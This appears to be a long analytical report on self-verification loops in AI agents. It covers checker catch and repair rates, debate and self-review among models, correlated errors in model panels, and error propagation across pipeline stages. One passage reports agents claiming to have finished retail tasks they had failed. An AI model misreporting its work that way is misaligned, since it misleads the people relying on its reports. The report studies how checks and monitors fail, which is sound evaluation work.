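Three tasks finished without triggering the loop. The other 397 break down as follows, with each workbook classified by its state before any repair.

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
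| Confirmed | 357 | 32 | 389 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8 (6 repaired, 2 not) | 8 |
| Total | 357 | 40 | 397 |

The checker caught 8 of 40 errors, a catch rate of 20% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 35%), so the escape probability is 80%. The repair rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%, but with so few cases the interval runs from about 41% to 93%.

The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, so by the rule of three its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.8%. The evidence that its flags are trustworthy is weaker, because it raised only eight. Even if only 69% of its flags were correct in the long run, all eight would still be correct 5% of the time.

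Another count from the same run is hard to reconcile with this table. The agent changed its output after the first pass on 26 tasks, which sent them through the loop again, and 22 of these ended up right. If the eight flagged tasks are among the 26, the agent also changed 18 workbooks that the table counts as confirmed, and 16 of those ended up right. If all 18 were wrong at first, the loop caught 26 of 56 errors (46%) and rescued 22 tasks instead of six. If the 16 were right all along, the agent revised 16 correct workbooks, which makes the false-alarm rate about 4.5%. The rates in the table therefore depend on when in the loop Leni classified each workbook.

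Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, fixed that point in advance. They studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line and check their own results. For each run, LLM judges located the first complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands through that solution in a fresh environment and graded the result with the official test. The agents caught 61.43% of wrong first solutions, three times Leni's rate, and 92.65% of the solutions they flagged as wrong were wrong. They repaired only 49.36% of the errors they found.

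### What a confirmation is worth

Before the check, 40 of Leni's 397 workbooks (10.1%) were wrong. Of the 389 workbooks the checker confirmed, 32 (8.2%) were wrong. The checker's confirmation should therefore make a user only slightly more confident in a workbook.

This is because the checker caught only 20% of wrong workbooks. It confirmed the other 80%, along with every correct one, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of an error by just 0.8. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For Leni's loop, the gain is 1.8 percentage points, from 89.9% to 91.8%.

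How far to trust a confirmation also depends on how often the work was right before the check. In Luo and colleagues' study, the agents' own checks caught far more errors than Leni's, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The study's average rates imply that about 31% of first solutions were right, so passing the check raised the chance of being correct from roughly 31% to 52%. Leni's confirmations are right more often because its main model is right more often. A team that compared the checkers only by the accuracy of confirmed work would pick Leni's, even though it catches fewer errors.

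Checks can also reduce silent failures without making any more answers correct. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a checker on 229 retail tasks. The checker rejected 83 of the 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of the 92 right ones (17%). In 48 of the 54 wrong outcomes that got through, the agent claimed to have finished the job, so 21% of tasks ended in silent failure. Without the rejections, 57% would have. Yet the success rate was 40.2%, hardly better than the 37.9% for a minimal version with no checker.

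Leni's loop reduced the number of wrong workbooks from 40 to 34. The checker flagged two of those 34, but the main model couldn't fix them, so the number of unflagged wrong workbooks fell from 40 to 32.

### When checking helps

Leni models the effect of the loop on accuracy with this formula:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the probability that the output is right before the check, and p′ is the probability afterwards.
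- f is the false-alarm rate.
- b is the breakage rate, the probability that a false alarm leads the agent to spoil a correct output.
- c is the catch rate.
- r is the repair rate, the probability that a flagged error ends as a correct output. A revision that replaces one wrong answer with another doesn't count.

The first term covers outputs that were right and stay right, and the second covers wrong outputs that the loop corrects. Subtracting p from both sides gives the gain:

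p′ − p = (1 − p)cr − pfb

Checking raises accuracy when (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. At p = 0.9, cr must be more than nine times fb. At p = 0.99, it must be more than 99 times fb, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. A checker that improves a weak pipeline can therefore make a strong one worse, even if its rates stay the same.

With Leni's rates, the gain is 0.101 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points. Leni notes that this matches the six rescues it measured, but the two must match because the rates come from the same counts (40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 6/397). A real test would take the rates from one set of tasks and predict the gain on another.

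Leni also says that the loop can't hurt, since f is about zero. If f were really 0.8% and every false alarm ruined a correct workbook, the loss would be about 0.8 points, or half the gain. We can't estimate b from this run because it had no false alarms.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) falsely told two coding agents that their correct code had failed a check, then let them revise it. GPT-5.6 broke its code in 1.4% of 2,143 cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% of 2,295. If a spreadsheet agent broke correct workbooks at similar rates, even a checker that wrongly flagged half of them would lower the share of correct workbooks by less than one percentage point.

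But small losses add up over a long job. On chains of 20 coding requests, perfectly accurate warnings raised the share that GPT-6 Astra completed from 49% to 64%. When the agent also received a false alarm after half of its correct submissions, the share fell to 53%. Each false alarm also typically led to six to eight extra model calls.

An agent can detect an error and still fail to fix it. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a test of agents that build financial models, Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated its workbook in every task but still failed the balance-sheet test in 40% of them. In one case, a check row showed that the balance sheet didn't balance, and the agent ran out of turns while looking for the cause.

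Leni estimates that a better catch rate could add up to 8 points, compared with 0.5 for a better repair rate. To gain all 8 points, the agent would have to catch and repair all 32 of the errors it now misses. At the current repair rate of 75%, catching them all would add about 6 points.

Running the loop more often is unlikely to close the gap. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy after self-correction into right answers kept and wrong answers fixed. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same split to each round, assuming the probabilities for each question stay fixed. Under this model, accuracy approaches cr/(cr + fb) in Leni's symbols. With no false alarms, this limit is 100%, so enough rounds would fix every workbook.

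Repair rates fall as the easy errors disappear. When Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6 that its code had failed, it repaired 30.0% of the errors in the first round. Had it kept repairing 30% of the remaining errors each round, it would have repaired 94% after eight rounds, but it repaired only 53.9%. Telling it which tests had failed raised the share repaired in a single round to 46.4%.

### Ten steps in a row

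Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each with the same success and error rates as Leni's spreadsheet tasks. Without the loop, the chance that every step is right is 0.899¹⁰, or about 35%. With the loop, it is 0.914¹⁰, or about 41%. At each step there is an 8.1% chance (32 in 397) of a wrong result that the checker confirms, so the chance of at least one such silent error in ten steps is 1 − 0.919¹⁰, or about 57%. In the remaining 2% of runs, the only errors are those the checker flagged but the agent couldn't repair.

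This calculation treats rates for whole tasks as rates for independent steps. Leni's data don't show that this is valid, because the 397 tasks were separate jobs and no workbook depended on an earlier one.

Such a calculation can be far off. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.0% of the individual requests. If failures were independent, about 3% of 20-request chains would be flawless, but 55.8% were. Failures clustered because some chains were hard for every model and a request that built on broken code failed about twice as often as one that built on working code. If errors clustered similarly in the ten-step pipeline, fewer than 57% of runs would have a silent error.

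The formula also predicts that the loop becomes more valuable as chains get longer. Leni's results on GAIA, a set of questions that require many tool calls, once seemed to show this. But the original score of 77.6% on 165 questions mixed single attempts with the best of several. The corrected score is 75.2%, about one point above an internal estimate for the version without the loop. That gain is no larger than the one on spreadsheets, so the prediction remains untested.

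### Where the 11 points came from

Claude Opus 4.6 on its own scored 80.25% on the spreadsheet tasks, 11 points below Leni's full system. Leni attributes 9.5 of those points to structure, meaning the prompt and the software around the model, and 1.5 to the loop. The version without the loop still included instructions for the main model to check its own work, so some of the 9.5 points may also come from checking.

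The score for that version is 89.75%, or 359 tasks, which is exactly 365 minus the six rescues. If Leni calculated it by subtraction, it is not separate evidence for the 1.5 points. If it came from a separate run, the exact match is a coincidence, because scores on this benchmark vary a good deal between runs. Shortcut (2025) ran its competing agent four times on the same 400 tasks and scored between 84.8% and 88.4%. Leni advises treating differences below about three points as unresolved.

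Shortcut's agent solved 98.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks it could solve on another attempt. Trying again might also have solved some of the tasks Leni failed. Leni has not compared the loop with repeated attempts at the same cost. Such a comparison would also need a way to choose the correct attempt without an answer key.

### Self-checking and separate checkers

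Leni also had Claude Opus 4.6 check its own workbooks in place of the small model, and the number of rescues fell from six to two. Leni attributes the loop's value to "the independence and specialization of the observer", but the swap changed both at once, so the result can't separate their effects.

| | General model | Model trained for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Produced the workbook | 2 rescues | Not tested |
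| Did not produce it | Not tested | 6 rescues |

Leni acknowledges that it needs a third checker, a general model from another provider that had no part in producing the workbook. If that model also rescued about six tasks, independence would be enough to explain the difference, but if it rescued about two, the training would be the more likely cause. The small model isn't fully independent either, because Leni trained it partly on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose work it checks.

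Each result also comes from a single run. If both runs started with about 40 wrong workbooks and the two checkers were equally good, eight rescues would split six to two or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had a similar problem. It tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. One review by the model that wrote them plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But pairing the two models did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer.

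To isolate the effect of authorship, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for lenient checkers and for errors that fool everyone, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found across 37 models that verifier gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Both results make it plausible that independence contributed to Leni's six rescues, though neither study involved spreadsheets.

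A checker can catch more errors simply by rejecting more work, including correct work. In Cuadron and Gupta's review test, three GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37 to 52% of other models' wrong code. They were also harsher on other models' correct code, rejecting 45 to 61% of it compared with 14 to 34% of their own. Overall, GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of wrong programs and 58% of correct ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. For the best of the ten reviewers, the catch rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by only 15 points. The gap for Leni's checker is 20 points, despite its low catch rate, because it raised no false alarms. Leni reports only the number of rescues for the self-checking version, which doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 missed more errors, repaired fewer of them or spoiled correct workbooks.

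## Panels of models that check each other

Leni's loop relied on a single checker. A panel instead puts the same question to several models, or several copies of one model, and treats their agreement as a sign that the answer is right. A panel can fail when discussion leads its members to abandon a right answer, or when they all make the same mistake, in which case no disagreement reveals the error.

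### Debate and self-review

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested two procedures that give models no new information. In a debate, three copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, for five rounds in all. In self-review, a single model answers, then reviews and revises its own answer.

Nilayam and colleagues used five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder problems in a mathematics set called MATH-500, the AIME mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each combination of model, question set and procedure is a cohort. They ran each cohort three times and analysed 14 of them,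 eight with debate and six with self-review.

A program compared each answer with the same agent's previous one and assigned one of four outcomes:

- The agent kept a right answer.
- The agent kept a wrong answer.
- The agent corrected a wrong answer.
- The agent replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one, which the paper calls miscorrection.

Nilayam and colleagues count any change of answer as a "detection". Under debate, agents changed their answers in 1.3% (Gemini on MATH-500) to 21.0% (GPT-4.1 on AIME) of comparisons. In every cohort, most changes (53% to 94%) ended in a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that models that notice a mistake usually fail to repair it. They predict that more agents or rounds can't raise accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer.

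### Right answers lost in revision

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model detected an error. The program counts a switch from 12π to 37.7 as a detection, though the two are almost equal. A bigger problem is that an agent can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues have no separate category for this fifth outcome. They count it as miscorrection because, they say, it accounts for under 2% of changes.

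Their own results for GPT-4.1's self-review on GPQA show that changed answers were much more common. Three runs of 198 questions give 594 pairs of answers. The published rates imply that the program could read both answers in 582 pairs, and that GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 126 of those (21.65%). Of the changed answers, 43 ended right and 83 wrong, but the total number of right answers fell by only 12, from 395 to 383 (2.02 percentage points).

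GPT-4.1 made 43 corrections but ended with 12 fewer right answers than it started with, so it must have overturned about 43 + 12 = 55 right answers, or 44% of its 126 changes. The 12 pairs with unreadable answers could move this count by up to 12 in either direction, so it lies between 43 and 67.

The table reconstructs the full result, assuming that the unreadable answers made no net difference.

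| First answer | Unchanged or unreadable | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 340 | – | 55 | 395 |
| Wrong | 128 | 43 | 28 | 199 |

GPT-4.1 changed 71 wrong answers and corrected 43 of them, a repair rate of 61% (52% to 73%, depending on how the unreadable answers are counted). The published miscorrection rate of 66% is therefore misleading, because most of the changes that ended wrong had started from a right answer, which makes them false alarms rather than failed repairs. GPT-4.1 changed 36% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones, but it started with twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

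The same thing happened when Llama 3.2 1B debated GSM8K problems. Its agents made 27 corrections but finished with about 81 fewer right answers than they started with, so roughly 108 of their 426 changes overturned right answers. Even if all the unreadable answers count in the paper's favour, these two cohorts contain about 130 overturned right answers. That is nearly 3% of the 4,587 changes in all 14 cohorts, so the 2% figure can't be correct even as an overall average.

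A changed answer can still be a useful warning. In GPT-4.1's self-review, 66% of changed answers were wrong, compared with 27% of unchanged answers. If a system held back every changed answer for review, it would flag 39% of the wrong final answers and 11% of the right ones. That would reduce silent failures, even though the self-review lowered accuracy.

### Where debate helped

Debate raised accuracy in four of the eight cohorts.

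| Debate cohort | Answers changed, per comparison | Changes that ended wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | +8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 1.7% | 53.4% | +5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 1.3% | 64.3% | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 3.1% | 73.1% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 8.4% | 66.9% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 9.2% | 78.7% | −1.0 |
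| GPT-4.1 nano, MATH-500 | 13.4% | 80.3% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | −9.0 |

The largest gain came in the cohort with the second-highest share of changes that ended wrong. On AIME, 363 of GPT-4.1's 431 changes ended wrong, but most of them replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The other 68 ended right, and the agents finished with 46 more right answers than they started with. This contradicts the prediction that debate can't help when most changes end wrong. Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that accuracy rises whenever corrections outnumber overturned right answers.

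The early gains that Nilayam and colleagues report more likely came from agents adopting another agent's correct answer than from majority voting, which the researchers suggest as the cause. Their accuracy figures don't seem to involve a vote. The final AIME score of 45.19% matches 244 correct answers out of the 540 that three agents gave individually, but no whole number of the 180 majority verdicts gives that percentage.

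Gemini's result on GPQA has a different explanation. The number of right answers rose by 97, but only 54 changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, so at least 43 of the extra right answers must have come from agents whose earlier answer was unreadable. Asking those agents again for a readable answer might have achieved much of this gain without a debate.

Studies of debate are more informative when they count both corrections and new errors. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded how the majority verdict changed among three copies of a model. In 6,525 debates between open models, discussion corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 right ones. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell by only half a point over 200 questions, although debate overturned six right majorities and corrected five wrong ones. Models with a reasoning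 mode also showed both effects in all eleven settings tested. The rate of revision alone reveals little, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but debate overturned 2.2% of Claude's right majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

Self-review also has mixed results. Zhang found that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on yes/no questions. These questions have only one wrong answer, so a model that changes its answer and ends up wrong must have started with the right one. On these questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

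In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found much better results on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Across five models, self-review corrected between 3% and 32.5% of all answers and overturned at most 2.1%. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and overturned 9.3%. Self-review seems to help most when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. It may help less when the model must judge whether a source supports a claim. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), panels disagreed with a single reference model on thousands of such judgements, and were right in 54%, 50% and 30% of these disagreements on three datasets.

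### Nine voters and one bad source

Models that vote without seeing one another's answers can't persuade each other to abandon a correct one. But they may still rely on the same bad source, as two reviewers would if both used the preliminary press release in the revenue example. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how much this matters in a simple mathematical model, using assumed error rates and no data from real systems.

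Nine voters each give a yes/no verdict. In 90% of cases, each voter has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 10%, a shared failure raises that chance to 80%, or to 90% in a more severe version. Within each type of case, the voters err independently.

Without shared failures, all nine are wrong with probability 0.2⁹, about one in two million, and all nine are right with probability 0.8⁹, about 13.4%. The chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong is therefore

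0.2⁹ / (0.2⁹ + 0.8⁹) ≈ 0.0000038

or about 4 in a million. With shared failures at 80%, both types of case contribute:

P(all wrong) = 0.9 × 0.2⁹ + 0.1 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 1.34%

P(all right) = 0.9 × 0.8⁹ + 0.1 × 0.2⁹ ≈ 12.08%

P(wrong, given a unanimous vote) = 1.34 / (1.34 + 12.08) ≈ 10.0%

Almost all of the first figure comes from the shared failures. If these failures raise the error rate to 90%, P(all wrong) becomes 0.9 × 0.2⁹ + 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87%, while P(all right) hardly changes. A unanimous verdict is then wrong 3.87 / (3.87 + 12.08) ≈ 24.3% of the time. This result also confirms that there are nine voters, since seven would give 20.2% and eleven would give 28.9%.

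Adding voters therefore doesn't make unanimity more trustworthy. In the 80% version, the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong stays at about 10% for any large panel, because voters are as likely to agree on the wrong answer during a shared failure as they are to agree on the right one under ordinary conditions. In the 90% version, that share keeps rising, because right unanimous verdicts become rarer faster than wrong ones as the panel grows. With 19 voters, a unanimous verdict is wrong slightly more often than right.

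Suppose a pipeline accepts unanimous verdicts and flags all others. With nine independent voters, about one case in two million would end in a silent failure. With shared failures, 1.3% or 3.9% of cases would.

### Why close votes can be the wrong ones to check

Teams often lack the resources to verify every verdict, so they may check only the cases that divided the voters most. Krishnamaneni and Kurni call this selective verification and test it with a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. The table, calculated from the model's assumptions, shows where the wrong verdicts are.

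| Vote | Share of cases (80% version) | Majority wrong (80% version) | Share of cases (90% version) | Majority wrong (90% version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

In the 80% version, the closest votes are the least reliable, so they are the right ones to check first. In the 90% version, the error rate falls and then rises as the margin widens. A 5–4 vote usually occurs when several voters err by chance in an ordinary case. During a severe shared failure, an average of 8.1 of the nine voters are wrong, so the wrong answer wins by a large majority. As a result, two thirds of wrong verdicts come from 9–0 and 8–1 votes, and only 19% from 5–4 and 6–3 votes.

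Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare three ways to spend the same number of checks, equal to the number of 5–4 and 6–3 votes.

| Wrong verdicts after checking | 80% version (26% of cases checked) | 90% version (24% of cases checked) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Largest expected benefit first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the 90% version, checking close votes does worse than checking cases at random. The best order there is to check all the unanimous votes, then the 5–4 votes, and then use the remaining checks on 8–1 votes. This removes 43% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 15% for checking close votes.

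These gains require a verifier that does not depend on the same bad source. If shared failures always mislead the verifier too, checking every case in the 80% version leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checks. Singh and Pawar's later gates had a similar weakness because they ran the same program as the first gate.

A team also has to know how often each kind of vote is wrong before it can choose the best order. A modest sample of cases with trusted answers can reveal the main danger, which is that unanimous verdicts are wrong. If 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. If 24.3% are wrong, the sample almost certainly contains one. A team that samples only disputed cases would never see these errors.

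### How often models make the same mistake

The model's assumptions can be compared with real panels through the error correlation. This is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. For two voters in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model,

correlation = q(1 − q)(r − p)² / (e(1 − e))

where q is the share of cases with a shared failure (0.1), p and r are the error rates without and with one, and e is the overall error rate. With r at 80%, e is 26% and the correlation is 0.17. With r at 90%, e is 27% and the correlation is 0.22.

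Real models' errors are at least as correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39 over 1,000 items and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on three other sets of tasks. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

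This 9.1% is close to the 10.0% in the milder version of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, but some of the errors Kohli counted are debatable. The correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and the panel's mistakes were concentrated on items where the annotators disagreed. Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, because it was 0.44, the highest of the four, on a task with fixed answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

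A realistic correlation between voters' errors doesn't guarantee a realistic rate of unanimous errors. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with each voter wrong 6% of the time, and half are hard, with each voter wrong 48% of the time. The overall error rate is 27% and the correlation is 0.22, as in the severe version of Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model. But when all nine voters agree, they are wrong only 0.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% in that model. The rates differ because voters split on the hard cases in this example, while a severe shared failure leads nearly all of them to the same answer.

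In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more fail together. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On multiple-choice GPQA questions, the average correlation was 0.25 and no question was missed by all 52 models. On programming problems, the average correlation was almost the same, 0.27, but all 18 models failed on 5 of 63.

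The format of the questions seems to matter as well. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions, there were ten that every model got wrong, compared with none in the multiple-choice version. Most pipelines produce free text, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole panel fails. But models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways, and a check could flag the disagreement.

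Models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

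Copies of a single model make an even weaker panel. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 GPT-4.1 answers, with one GPQA question per set. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets.

Mixing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models, using classifiers that judge from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This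 share depends on each model's own error rate as well as the correlation, so using a less accurate model from another family can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

For the same reason, a panel may be no more accurate than its best member. Kohli's nine models reached 72.0% by majority vote on the main task, against 71.8% for the best one alone, and on the other three tasks the best model beat the panel. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A team with the budget for nine votes may do better to use its strongest model and spend the rest on checks against an independent source.

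## How small upstream changes spread through two enterprise assistants

The studies so far mostly test whether an answer is right and whether a check detects wrong ones. People who maintain a pipeline also need to know which handoffs enlarge a small change and which damp it. In May 2026, Nilayam and Nayak published QUIVER, a method that measures this by comparing runs stage by stage. They applied it to two business assistants in production (System P and System Q) and to a public question-answering chain.

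### Error permeability in ordinary software

The idea has a precedent in software engineering. *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software* (Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, 2001) defined error permeability as the probability that an error at a module's input leads to an error at its output. Each input-output pair has its own value.

The researchers took their measurements on software that stops aircraft on short runways by braking a cable. For each input, they flipped each of its 16 bits at ten different moments in 25 simulated landings, with one flip per run, for a total of 4,000 runs. They compared each run with an unaltered run of the same landing and counted any difference as an error.

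One input is a register that counts pulses from the rotating cable drum. An error there corrupted the software's pulse count in 48.0% of runs. An error in the pulse count corrupted the target pressure in 47.7%, an error in the target corrupted the valve command in 88.4%, and an error in the command corrupted the valve register in 86.0%. Multiplying along the path gives the chance that the original error reaches the valve this way:

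0.480 × 0.477 × 0.884 × 0.860 ≈ 17.4%

Errors in the same register can reach the valve by three other paths, with products of 13.2%, 5.3% and 0.2%. In a later paper, *EPIC* (Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, 2004), the researchers combine parallel paths by multiplying the chances that each path does not carry the error and subtracting the result from one. This gives 32% for the four paths. The formula assumes that the paths are independent, which they warn "can rarely be assumed". The two largest paths both begin with the pulse count, so neither can carry the error unless the count is wrong. If every later step always passed the error on, the formula would give 73% for these two paths together, but the true figure would be 48%.

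Errors can also leave the software and return to it. One check caught errors that started in the drum register, passed through the valve, changed how the simulated aircraft slowed down, and came back in through the pressure sensor. An AI agent creates a similar loop when it writes a wrong value to a database and later reads it back, and a diagram of the agent's stages may not show it.

The aircraft software always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference must come from the flipped bit. LLM stages often give different outputs for identical inputs, and most of those differences are harmless. Because a yes-or-no comparison would find "errors" nearly everywhere, QUIVER measures the size of each difference instead.

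### Measuring the distance between two outputs

QUIVER compares two runs, usually on the same input, by computing the distance between their outputs at each stage. A distance of 0 means no difference. The calculation depends on the type of output.

| Type of output | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category or yes/no value | 0 if equal, 1 if not | "FAQ" becomes "troubleshoot": 1 |
| Set | One minus the shared items divided by all distinct items | Two sets of 20 documents share 15, so 1 − 15/25 = 0.4 |
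| Ranked list | Edits needed, relative to length | One of ten results replaced: 0.1 |
| Number | Difference divided by the larger value | $436 million becomes $426 million: 0.023 |
| Text | One minus the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings | Similarity of 0.96: 0.04 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For an output with several fields, QUIVER takes a weighted average of their distances. A field that determines which stage runs next has twice the weight of one that a later stage only reads, and a field kept only for the logs has zero weight. Suppose a planning stage changes its category (distance 1), slightly rewords its task description (0.1) and rewrites a log note. The combined distance is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or 0.7.

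Edge sensitivity is the average of the downstream distance divided by the upstream distance:

sensitivity = average of (downstream distance / upstream distance)

The average includes only pairs of runs with an upstream distance above 0.01, to avoid dividing by values near zero. If a search query changes by 0.2 and the retrieved documents change by 0.4, the ratio for that pair is 2. Nilayam and Nayak call a handoff an amplifier if its sensitivity is above 1 and an absorber if it is below 1.

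Occurrence-lift ignores the size of the change. It is the probability that the downstream output changes when the upstream output has changed, minus the probability that it changes when the upstream output has not:

lift = P(downstream changes | upstream changed) − P(downstream changes | upstream unchanged)

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, much as the untouched runs do when researchers measure a marginal effect. Edge sensitivity is not corrected for these changes.

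The distances for different types of output have no common scale, so the dividing line at 1 is less meaningful than it looks. Replacing one document in a set of 20 gives a distance of about 0.1, while changing a single category gives 1. A handoff from a set to a category can therefore count as an amplifier just because of how QUIVER measures the two.

### An average that hides a few large jumps

System P is a conversational assistant. A rewriter turns the user's message into search queries, and a retrieval stage fetches document fragments. Meanwhile, a signal-analysis stage classifies the message, for example as small talk. A planner then decides what to do, and a composer writes the reply. The results below come from 1,500 recorded runs.

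| Handoff | Mean ratio (sensitivity) | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → retrieval | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Signal analysis → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Retrieval → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval → composer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner → composer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

When the queries change, the retrieved fragments almost always change too, and they almost never change otherwise (a lift of 0.994 from rewriter to retrieval). In half of the pairs, the change shrinks to 65% or less of its original size, but a minority of large jumps pulls the mean ratio up to 1.128.

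A made-up example shows how few jumps this takes. If nine pairs out of ten have a ratio of 0.65 and the tenth has a ratio of 5.43, the mean is 1.128. Nilayam and Nayak report that the large ratios at such handoffs range from about 3 to 7. They suggest that retrieval has a tipping point, so that most rewordings bring back similar fragments but some bring back very different ones. The rare jumps matter more than the average for cascade risk, because a small error that usually fades may occasionally change most of the evidence the assistant relies on.

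The label "amplifier" is also uncertain here. The rewriter's mean comes from 266 pairs. With ratios distributed as in the made-up example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.30, even if all the pairs were independent.

A low lift doesn't prove that a handoff is harmless. The composer writes free text, which may vary even when the plan doesn't. If its reply changes in 90% of the pairs where the plan is unchanged, the lift from planner to composer can't exceed 0.10, even if every change of plan produces a very different reply.

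### Variation that starts downstream

A high sensitivity can also come from random variation in the receiving stage. System Q uses a fast and a slow LLM, a company search, a reranker that reorders the search results, and a generator that writes the answer. Between runs on the same input, the fast LLM's output differs by 0.180 on average and the generator's by 0.178. The generator's output therefore varies no more than the fast LLM's, yet the published sensitivity between these two stages is 3.039.

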